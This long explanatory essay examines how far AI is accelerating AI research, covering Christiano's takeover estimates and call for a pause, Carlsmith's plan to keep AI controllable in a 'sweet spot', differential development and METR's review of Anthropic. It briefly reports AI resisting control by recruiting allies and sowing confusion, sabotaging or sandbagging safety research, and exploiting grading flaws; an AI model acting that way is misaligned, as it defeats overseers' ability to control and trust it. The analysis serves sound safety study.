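Christiano did think that time closer to the danger was considerably more valuable, because safety research then becomes more useful and attracts more investment. He guessed that most of the safety community's current work was worth less than a tenth as much as work done nearer to catastrophe. But he thought faster progress had probably gone from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and that the later slowdown made up for much, but not all, of the apparent harm. The Conjecture researchers agreed, except that they put the change at GPT-2, a year earlier, so the two sides were closer than the post's title suggests.

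The reply applies less well to AI that does research. It assumes, first, that the other inputs to AI progress don't speed up as much, so progress has to wait for them. In 2023, companies still had to wait for people to train as researchers after an unexpected advance. When the advance is AI that does research better, that wait largely disappears, and the share regained falls. It probably doesn't fall to zero, because chip factories and data centres still take years to build.

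There is a little evidence on this assumption. A commenter from the research group AI Impacts looked at past advances in AI and other technologies, and reported that a large advance seemed to have no effect on the proportional rate of progress afterwards. If that held generally, nothing would be regained. But as the commenter pointed out, there were few data, and the analysis was unpublished and far from rigorous.

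The reply also depends on later time being worth more, which stops being a reason to speed up once that later time arrives. A speed-up in the last year before dangerous AI uses up the most valuable time and leaves almost none in which to regain it. Christiano's reasoning in 2023 therefore implies that speeding up becomes more harmful as the danger approaches. He allowed for something like this, noting that if catastrophically risky AI was coming very soon, current progress could do significant net harm.

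### Christiano's call for a pause

Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that by November 2026 Christiano saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and said so when he opened a series of public lectures in Toronto. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military.

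A week later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he put the risk of AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He put the three-year risk of takeover near 50% if AI companies fail to act (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026). These are one expert's judgements, not the output of a model. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

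*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants companies to stop improving their methods for pre-training and reinforcement learning, the two main stages of building a model, until their security is much better. He is not proposing a halt to all AI work. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' algorithmic work. Fixing this would take at least months, possibly six to twelve.

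The reason to pause now is to be able to slow down later. If a company builds very powerful AI and then holds it back for safety, a rival country could steal the model, or the methods for making it, and carry on alone. Knowing this, the company might not dare to wait. Slowing down may also become harder as AI grows more capable. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) describes another of the lectures, in which Christiano warned that an AI resisting control could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether AI, a company or the government was to blame for a crisis.

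Christiano's call for a pause is broadly consistent with his earlier views. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano's picture is very close to the one he might have given in 2016, apart from the timing. The call also fits his 2023 comments, since a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year leaves little time to make up later for what is lost by speeding up now.

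The change in timing is large, though. Christiano used to be known for expecting a gradual takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his forecast that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times the normal rate. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, it would come before the world had seen such growth, and governments would not have had the years of visible upheaval that might have pushed them to prepare. According to Constantin, Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and to METR's findings at Anthropic.

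Christiano admits that few people share his view on pausing. Even some sympathetic people think others are now overreacting about how soon superintelligence could arrive. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz calls superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility but worries that some treat it as the baseline. Still, he has seen no plan that would make it likely to go well if it arrived then.

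According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects better grading of models' work, and fixes for models exploiting flaws in that grading, to help for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, but he still hopes that AI systems will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion.

### The ordering problem

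The fourth argument is that this hope gets the order wrong. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Cotra, writes that every major AI company plans to use AI to work out how to make AI safe, and that this sounds circular. In a 2024 passage that Carlsmith quotes, Leahy and colleagues call it an "ordering error", arguing that people need to have achieved alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively.

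On this view, people have to either check or trust an AI's alignment research before they act on it. People who can check it thoroughly already understand a good deal about alignment. Those who can't have to trust the AI, and they have good reason to do that only if it is already aligned, which is what the research was supposed to achieve. Running a million copies of the AI only produces more research that nobody can rely on. Humans must therefore make the main advance themselves.

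Optimists answer with the stepwise argument. Leahy and colleagues reply that such arguments never account for "the cost of alignment". They say the arguments rely on somebody or something solving the problem at some point in the sequence, but no one explains how, beyond saying that the AIs will help.

People who accept the ordering problem disagree about which humans could make the advance. Some would leave it to human researchers as they are now. As of early 2024, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky thought even that was too hopeful. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was among the first to study the dangers of superintelligence. They held that humanity should find ways to enhance human minds, for example by uploading them to computers, and let the resulting smarter people work on technical alignment, rather than attempt it at its current level of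 intelligence. Because this would probably take a long time, Carlsmith infers that the plan needs something like a sustained global pause in the meantime.

When Bostrom argued for cognitive enhancement, he had to account for the possibility that it would bring superintelligence sooner. The MIRI plan avoids that trade-off by stopping AI development first, but the pause must last until the enhancement works.

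Others ask for less, including Lifland (2026), who wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible to gain time for negotiating an international slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, even allowing for companies' "nebulous plans" to speed up safety research with AI. This argument holds even if AI does useful alignment work, as long as that work doesn't solve the problem within a year or two.

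Carlsmith's answer to the ordering problem starts from the fact that an AI can be safe either because it doesn't want to seize power or because it can't. Leahy and colleagues' argument assumes that only the first reason is enough. But if monitoring and security leave an AI no realistic way to overpower humanity, people can put it to work before anyone has solved alignment. This is why the "sweet spot" matters so much to Carlsmith's case.

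He sketches a strategy in which developers strengthen their safeguards, bring AI up to the sweet spot and hold it there for as long as they can. While there, they use it for as much safety research as possible, including research on AI's motives. They move on to the "spicy zone", his name for the region beyond the sweet spot where AI could overpower humanity, only once they have learned enough about shaping those motives. If the MIRI leaders are right that only enhanced humans can finish the safety research, AI could also help enhance them, for instance with brain scanning and the other science that uploading requires.

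If developers can pause for only a limited time, the strategy also favors pausing in the sweet spot, when AI would drive the safety research, over pausing earlier, when humans would do most of it. Carlsmith doesn't think this settles the matter. Early pauses might make later ones easier by giving companies and governments practice, and he grants that people are right to be suspicious of a plan to race toward danger and stop at the last second.

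Carlsmith's answer weakens the ordering problem considerably, because it shows that people can use AI safely before they know how to align it. It does less to show that they can rely on the results. An AI that can't seize power can still do poor safety research, by mistake or on purpose, and Carlsmith lists both failures among the main objections to his approach. People would need good enough ways to check the work, but that is a smaller task than solving alignment first. They would also have to keep frontier AI in the sweet spot despite competitive pressure, and Christiano doubts that any company can do that while its models and methods are so easy to steal.

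## The case for directing the gains toward safety

Optimists and pessimists mostly argue about where AI help will lead if people use it as they please. A third camp holds that developers, governments and donors can choose which work AI speeds up first. They build on Bostrom's idea of differential technological development, but disagree about who should choose and which kinds of work AI can speed up without also bringing the danger closer.

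### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published his version of this case on 27 November 2023 in his essay "My techno-optimism". Supporters of "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, wanted technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin proposed a more selective alternative, d/acc, in which people would speed up technologies that protect against attack and prefer those that work without a central authority. The d stands for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy, according to imToken, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets. Buterin (2024), in *The d/acc Vision*, applied the label to biological defence, decentralised AI and longevity research. CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin champions decentralized defense against AI risks* reports that a year after the essay he urged caution about AI and still preferred defensive technology to centralised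 control.

It is easiest to favour defence when attackers and defenders need different things. For example, an air filter that removes viruses does not help anyone make a virus. Alignment research fits this pattern less well, because the system that people need protection from is also the product. Speeding up defence also does not by itself hold back a company that goes ahead regardless.

### Tools for getting through the transition

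The research group Forethought has worked out a version specific to AI. It wants people to build "AI tools for existential security", which would help humanity avoid threats to its survival. Some, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems, would help people see dangers coming. Others would help rivals cooperate. For instance, an AI arms inspector could examine a country's secrets without passing them on. A third group would address particular dangers by automating alignment research, improving computer security or monitoring for new pathogens.

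Much of this overlaps with Carlsmith's list of jobs for AI labour, but Forethought also argues that people can bring these tools forward. Companies will eventually build most tools that somebody wants to buy, so nobody is likely to advance one by decades. But companies take time and leave gaps. A determined group might bring a fashionable product forward by only weeks or months, but a tool with few paying customers by perhaps years. When AI is improving quickly, a few months can decide whether a protective tool arrives before or after the danger it is meant for. In the earlier worked example, safety research at four times its present speed was ready only half a year early.

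The other attraction is that a charity or a single company can build a forecasting tool on its own, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires competing developers to agree.

One objection is that politicians and businesses will get good forecasts and negotiating tools anyway, because they would pay well for them. Extra effort should therefore go to safety research, which has fewer customers. Forethought's researchers reply that even a short head start can matter, and that these tools won't necessarily be among the most profitable. Both points seem fair, but the objection is still a good reason to make safety research a high priority. Some of the other tools are also risky. Better coordination could help a small group seize power, and a tool that makes promises binding would also make threats binding.

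Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a work-in-progress note, applies the same idea to governments. Most proposals for an international AI project would give it control of all frontier development, often by reserving for it every training run above some threshold of computing power. That would block the most helpful systems along with the most dangerous ones. The note proposes reserving only large training runs aimed at AI that can automate AI research or chip design, or produce catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. It includes AI research because fully automating it could lead to a fast takeoff.

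Governments would meanwhile encourage what the author calls "artificial wisdom", including AI for forecasting, policy advice, ethical deliberation and finding deals between rivals. They could offer grants and prizes, or promise to buy access to any system that reaches a certain standard. A country might even want its adversary to have some of these abilities, since both sides benefit from a treaty they both want.

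The author expects the restrictions to be enforceable because only a handful of companies can afford such training runs, and because those companies could still make large profits from AI that can't do AI research. The argument about profits is weaker now that AI companies sell coding agents that also do much of the companies' own research work. Under the rule, they would lose a good part of their business. A reader of the note asked which models would be prohibited, and the author admits that outsiders might retrain a permitted model into a prohibited one.

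### How to speed up one kind of work

A safety team that wants AI to take over more of its work can start with tasks that come up often, have clear inputs and outputs, and are just beyond what current models can do. It then needs examples to train a model on. Because finished papers mainly show what worked, the team should also keep its drafts, meeting notes and failed attempts so the model can learn how researchers get to a result.

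The team also needs a way to score the work, because developers improve what they can measure. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, points out that benchmarks already measure how well AI does capabilities research, and that some data companies sell tasks for training AI to do it. Existing benchmarks for safety research cover only particular parts of the work, such as auditing a model for hidden problems. frmsaul proposes a large benchmark that covers as much of the field as possible.

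A benchmark for AI safety research would consist of tasks with measurable progress, such as making a model resist attempts to get round its safeguards or finding out what researchers have hidden in a model. Safety researchers could use the scores to decide which tasks to delegate to which model. An unexpectedly low score might also reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose. A public ranking would give companies a reason to compete to build the best safety research assistant, which frmsaul would welcome.

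The benchmark would leave out some of the most important questions, as frmsaul acknowledges. People would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, and a score on today's models can't show whether a technique will keep working on smarter ones. Automating the measurable tasks might free researchers to work on the rest.

Developers can also give defenders early access to new models. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to security researchers and partner organisations. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these, and Anthropic reported that 90.6% of those checked were real flaws and 62.4% were as serious as the model's rating implied. But people still have to fix the flaws, and Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential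 Open-Source Security Flaws* that checking, disclosing and patching had become the bottleneck. How much early access helps therefore depends on how much defenders can get done before attackers have similar models.

More computing power may be the most effective way to speed up safety research, and a company can move it from capabilities agents to safety agents as easily as the reverse. In the earlier worked example, safety research had to become more than three times as fast once capabilities research doubled its speed. By Redwood Research's formula, a fourfold labour uplift alone makes research 2.15 times as fast. Slightly more than doubling the safety team's computing power would bring that to three times. If safety had been using 5% of the company's research computing, taking the extra from the other 95% would slow capabilities research by less than 3%. The 5% is invented, and the formula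 is a guess about capabilities research, but doubling a small share takes little from a large one whatever the exact figures.

### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification is an example of what can happen when AI reduces the labour that protective work requires. Engineers write a specification, which states exactly what a program must do or must never do, and then prove mathematically that the program meets it. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, a proof can cover every possible input.

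Such proofs used to take too much work for almost any ordinary software. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). The usual estimate is that verifying it took 20 person-years. Jane Street, a trading firm, puts it at 25 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, with about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of reusable code). Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a verification company, in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

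The team started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. They turned each test into a statement about all inputs up to a certain size, and Claude wrote a proof of it. The core of a proof checker called Rocq then verified every step. Claude also wrote patches for the bugs it found. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs and about 180 million lines of proofs.

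Nobody has to read those lines. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that it doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. Automatic checking therefore avoids the ordering problem for this one kind of work.

The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests feed data into the libraries. For any input under 64 MB, the compiled test program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. That result holds in a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V chip, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux, running one thread at a time.

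The proofs don't show that the libraries give correct answers or have no other bugs. OpenNET notes that the proofs also don't cover problems caused by multithreading, linking to other code as a program runs, or malfunctioning hardware. Most people's computers don't have RISC-V chips, and the x86 chips in ordinary PCs are harder to model. But a week after Anthropic's announcement, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86.

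Comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years exaggerates the gain, because a few weeks is calendar time while the seL4 figure counts labour. The seL4 team also proved that the kernel does what its specification describes, which is much more than proving that it doesn't crash. A better comparison is Theorem's earlier project *lf-lean*, in which AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language, Rocq, into another, Lean, and proved the translation correct. This took about two person-days, against an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. That is a roughly 300-fold saving, although the estimate is the company's own and the task suits AI unusually well.

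AI has since proved more demanding properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's agents to prove that code from the messaging app Signal keeps its security guarantees, including secrecy and authentication. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions that people have to trust. The proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

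People now have to put their effort into those trusted lines. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the software. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties that were proved instead of talking about "formally verified software". The post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* shows why, reporting that fuzz tests on a verified compression program found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software the program relied on. Users also have to adopt the code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends choosing widely used programs and planning for adoption from the start.

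The case is good evidence that people can direct AI's gains to protective work, at least where a machine can check the answer. More secure software would make AI models harder to steal, a risk that worries Christiano. But it wouldn't solve alignment, because nobody knows how to write a specification for good motives.

### Skills that serve both kinds of research

*AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* calls for benchmarks on which a model must prove its code correct as well as pass tests. Such benchmarks would push developers toward safer software, but also toward models that are better at programming and mathematics, and so probably better at AI research.

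The problem is more serious for a proposal that safety researchers debated in 2026, which was to make models better at the conceptual side of alignment. Its supporters hope to get AI that is good at alignment research before it is dangerously capable in general. Critics reply that AI agents are bad at conceptual alignment work for much the same reasons that they are bad at inventing new AI methods. The agents judge arguments poorly and are unreliable when there is no known answer. A training technique that fixes these weaknesses for alignment would probably fix them for capabilities too, much as chain-of-thought prompting helped with many kinds of tasks.

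Supporters answer that some skills are easier to separate. Moral philosophy doesn't come down to predicting the world, so a model that gets better at it may not become a much better engineer. They also argue that a new training technique is likely to spread to every field, while recordings of philosophers at work mostly teach a model to reason about philosophy, just as texts in a rare language mostly teach it that language. This suggests that safety researchers should prefer building specialised datasets to inventing general methods. They could also test a model on both safety and capabilities research before and after the training, to see whether it improved more at safety.

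frmsaul has a simpler defence, which is that companies already put so much talent and money into capabilities that any spillover from a safety benchmark would be small by comparison. This is plausible for coding and running experiments. It is less reassuring about skills that companies aren't already training. A model that practises finding holes in AI control schemes, for example, also learns how to get round them, and there may be no commercial project that would have taught it the same thing.

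### An excuse for going faster

Another worry is that people will call whatever they already wanted to build "differential". Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of safety research that also advanced capabilities. *a note about differential technological development* argues that many people at AI companies who justify capabilities work by its benefits for alignment are doing more harm than good.

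The note distinguishes parallel work, which more researchers can finish sooner, from serial work, in which each step has to wait for the one before. Suppose a theory needs five years of successive steps, and the experiments around it need a thousand researcher-months. A project completes two hundred of those researcher-months but brings dangerous AI half a year closer. Extra staff could have done those experiments, but they couldn't make up the lost half-year of theory. A project that adds two units of alignment progress for every unit of capabilities progress can therefore still do more harm than good.

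AI help weakens this argument somewhat, because an agent that reasons faster than a person can also shorten serial work. But it can't shorten work where each step has to wait for a long experiment to finish or for people to understand the last result.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* adds that vague claims that work will eventually help alignment are easy to make and hard to rebut, and that there are too few alignment researchers to answer them all. A developer who makes such a claim should at least name the protective task, show that safety research gained more than capabilities research, and say how much computing power it moved to safety work.

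### What would have happened anyway

Other critics think that safety researchers worry too much about advancing capabilities as a side effect. They would judge a piece of work against what would have happened without the team's work, instead of applying the usual test of whether it advances safety more than capabilities. Somebody else would soon have made most capabilities advances, they argue, while much safety research would not have happened at all.

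Suppose a project moves safety forward by six weeks and capabilities by eight, so it fails the usual test of advancing safety more than capabilities. But if rival companies were about to make the same discovery, the project might bring dangerous AI only one week closer. If nobody else would have done the safety work, all six weeks of safety progress also count, and the project is worth doing. A team that insists on the usual test may end up doing harmless but useless work, because serious alignment research sometimes requires thinking in detail about how more powerful AI would work.

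The same correction applies to safety. Companies would have made their chatbots follow instructions anyway, because customers want that, so a project that helps them do it deserves less credit than it appears to. The six weeks might also shrink to one.

One rough guess, from a forum discussion of safety research's side effects on capabilities, is that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and ignored those effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Adding a tenth more capabilities researchers might speed it up by 3%. If that is about right, safety researchers needn't avoid a useful project because of a small side effect. A leading AI company can't so easily excuse its own effect on capabilities by saying that someone else would do the work, because its rivals say the same thing and have that company in mind.

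## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

All three cases depend on how much AI has sped up AI research. Until recently, outsiders had to judge this mostly from what AI companies chose to publish. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal records for eleven weeks. METR's assessment is the best public evidence, although readers can't check most of the material it relies on.

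### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

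METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that a program or another model can grade. METR said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team wasn't unanimous about the central estimate either.

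Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's plainer summary that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years up to October 2025.

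That interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers possible errors in each model's score, but not METR's choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how difficulty varies across the benchmark tasks, and other assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR thought most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's best models also score near the maximum on more and more of the benchmarks, which makes further improvement harder to measure.

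The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores showed, in which case part of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which could make the comparison misleading. The published data don't show which explanation is right.

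Unlike other outsiders, METR could see scores for models Anthropic had never released, and could date each model from the day most employees got access to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models make that hard to believe. But METR worked from Anthropic's records of those models and didn't try them itself.

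### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI assistance now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't a cause.

It is hard to settle how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic, because the staff interviewed did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

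Progress has also accelerated before without much help from AI agents. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and dated the change to April 2024. Around then, developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and to more reinforcement learning. A separate Epoch AI analysis found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, and reasoning models seemed to be driving it.

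A doubled pace therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is doing the research, because a better training method can have the same effect. The earlier doubling also makes METR's result more striking. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so if Anthropic's models followed the general trend, the recent doubling of Anthropic's pace came on top of most of the earlier one.

The 80% figure depends on METR's judgement of evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made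 METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

METR controlled its conclusions and could say publicly where a redaction mattered, so Anthropic couldn't simply have dictated the result. But METR acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can only partly examine the reasons for METR's expert opinion.

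Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. According to Brinsa, the company's public position in August was that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Its private central estimate was a speedup of just below two times, and METR calculated 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

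For now, AI mostly helps people do research. As METR understood it, AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is why some commentators now extrapolate to superintelligence.

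### From a doubled pace to labour uplift

Cotra estimates that doubling the pace requires a labour uplift of four to nine times, rising to about ten. This estimate follows from METR's result in three steps.

Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used in training and "compute multipliers", the software improvements that let a company get more from the same computing power. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. Call the normal yearly growth from software *a* and the normal yearly growth from computing power *k*:

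normal pace = *a* + *k*

doubled pace = 2*a* + 2*k*

If software normally contributes *a* to AI progress and computing power contributes *k*, then doubling the pace of progress without faster growth in computing power requires software to contribute 2*a* + *k*. That is 2 + *k*/*a* times its normal contribution. Redwood Research assumes that software drives two thirds of normal progress, which makes *k* half of *a*, so software would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. If software and computing power normally contribute equally, software would have to improve three times as fast.

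The second step converts the speed-up in software progress into an equivalent increase in labour. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally, the speed of software progress is proportional to the square root of each. Without extra computing power, tripling the speed therefore takes nine times the labour, and multiplying it by 2.5 takes 6.25 times. Cotra widens the range for the software speed-up to between two and three times, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. That range is equivalent to multiplying labour by four to nine.

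The answer depends heavily on METR's estimate. The table shows the results of the same two steps for other possible figures, if AI causes the whole acceleration and software normally drives half to two thirds of progress.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Speed of software progress needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
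| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

If AI causes only 80% of a doubling, it raises the pace to 1.8 times by itself, and the uplift needed falls to between 4.8 and 6.8. The result depends just as much on the labour exponent, which Cotra in effect sets at 0.5. At 0.7, the top of Redwood Research's range, doubling the pace takes an uplift of only 3.7 to 4.8. At 0.3, the bottom of the range, it takes 21 to 39, which is hard to reconcile with anything Anthropic's staff have reported.

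The third step raises the figure to about ten. Before AI helped much, developers made up for discoveries getting harder by hiring more people and adding computing power. When research moves twice as fast, discoveries also get harder twice as fast, but developers still hire at roughly the old rate, so AI has to make up the difference. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain.

Cotra notes that this fits surprisingly well with informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, in which staff reported that the company's most capable internal model made them about twelve times faster on average. The polls are weak confirmation, though, because staff voted with emoji reactions, METR treated the results as very loose evidence, and Cotra's own estimate could easily have come out at four or twenty with different assumptions.

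### What researchers say about their own productivity

Many of the larger figures for labour uplift come from asking people how much AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this estimate plausible but says the true uplift was probably somewhat lower.

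Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's post on the fourfold claim, thought the actual speedup was much lower. He guessed, with low confidence, that it was about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. He believed that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought about the question would also say something closer to 1.5 than to 4. He complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey and had left out what people were asked and how long they spent answering.

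Greenblatt also disputed what Anthropic had inferred from the survey. The company estimated that doubling overall progress would take about a fortyfold uplift, roughly ten times what it had observed. By his formula, fivefold would be enough, and he understood that the AI Futures Project's model required about eightfold. A company that accepts the fivefold threshold should be alarmed by a survey result of fourfold, which would seem reassuring if the threshold were fortyfold.

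METR (2026) had similar complaints about an earlier Anthropic staff survey, which the company used in February to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

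Answers to METR's own survey depended heavily on the wording of the question. In May, METR (2026) reported that respondents' median estimate was that AI had made them three times as fast, but they thought it had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR had expected speed to overstate value, as it does for the researcher with forty charts in the earlier example. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even these lower figures.

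Greenblatt's scepticism about the survey was reasonable, but his own estimates may have been too low. Redwood Research's formula converts an uplift of 1.55 into an overall speed-up in progress of only about 1.2, and Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range. Better models may explain some of the difference, since Greenblatt was writing about Mythos Preview and METR was looking at October. His forecast would still be nearly right if the true figure is at the bottom of METR's range.

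### More code, but how much more research?

Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions, but it can overstate how much AI helps. Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in merged code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because it doesn't account for quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of an engineer's time, because it would never have spent that long on them.

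Kwa argued that the figure is still informative. If each line of code is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree. A formula like Redwood Research's shows how Kwa's argument can work. If coding counts for half of research, eight times as much code makes research √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. If it counts for a third, research becomes twice as productive. But if AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, Anthropic has only quadrupled its useful code, and these gains fall to 2 and about 1.6 times.

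People have to review the code that AI writes, and Anthropic warns that this review will become the bottleneck in AI development if they can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

AI-written work can also pass a test without being usable. METR's *Notes* report that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. METR's estimate for Anthropic relies heavily on tasks that a computer can grade, so it may overstate progress on work that takes more judgement. This objection is strongest against the level of ability that benchmarks suggest. It affects the acceleration only if the gap between passing tests and doing useful work has grown.

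The best-known evidence against large gains is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which AI made software developers take 19% longer on their tasks, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR later tried to measure the effect again, but METR (2026) explains that cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour had probably changed who took part, and that time records were unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much. Such trials get harder as agents improve, because the time a developer spends on one task is hard to measure when they are supervising several agents.

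This is consistent with METR's finding at Anthropic. A company can write eight times as much code and make only twice as much progress, because code is a poor measure of research and progress also depends on computing power. So anyone who takes the eightfold or twelvefold figure as the speedup in AI progress is overestimating it.

### No figure for safety

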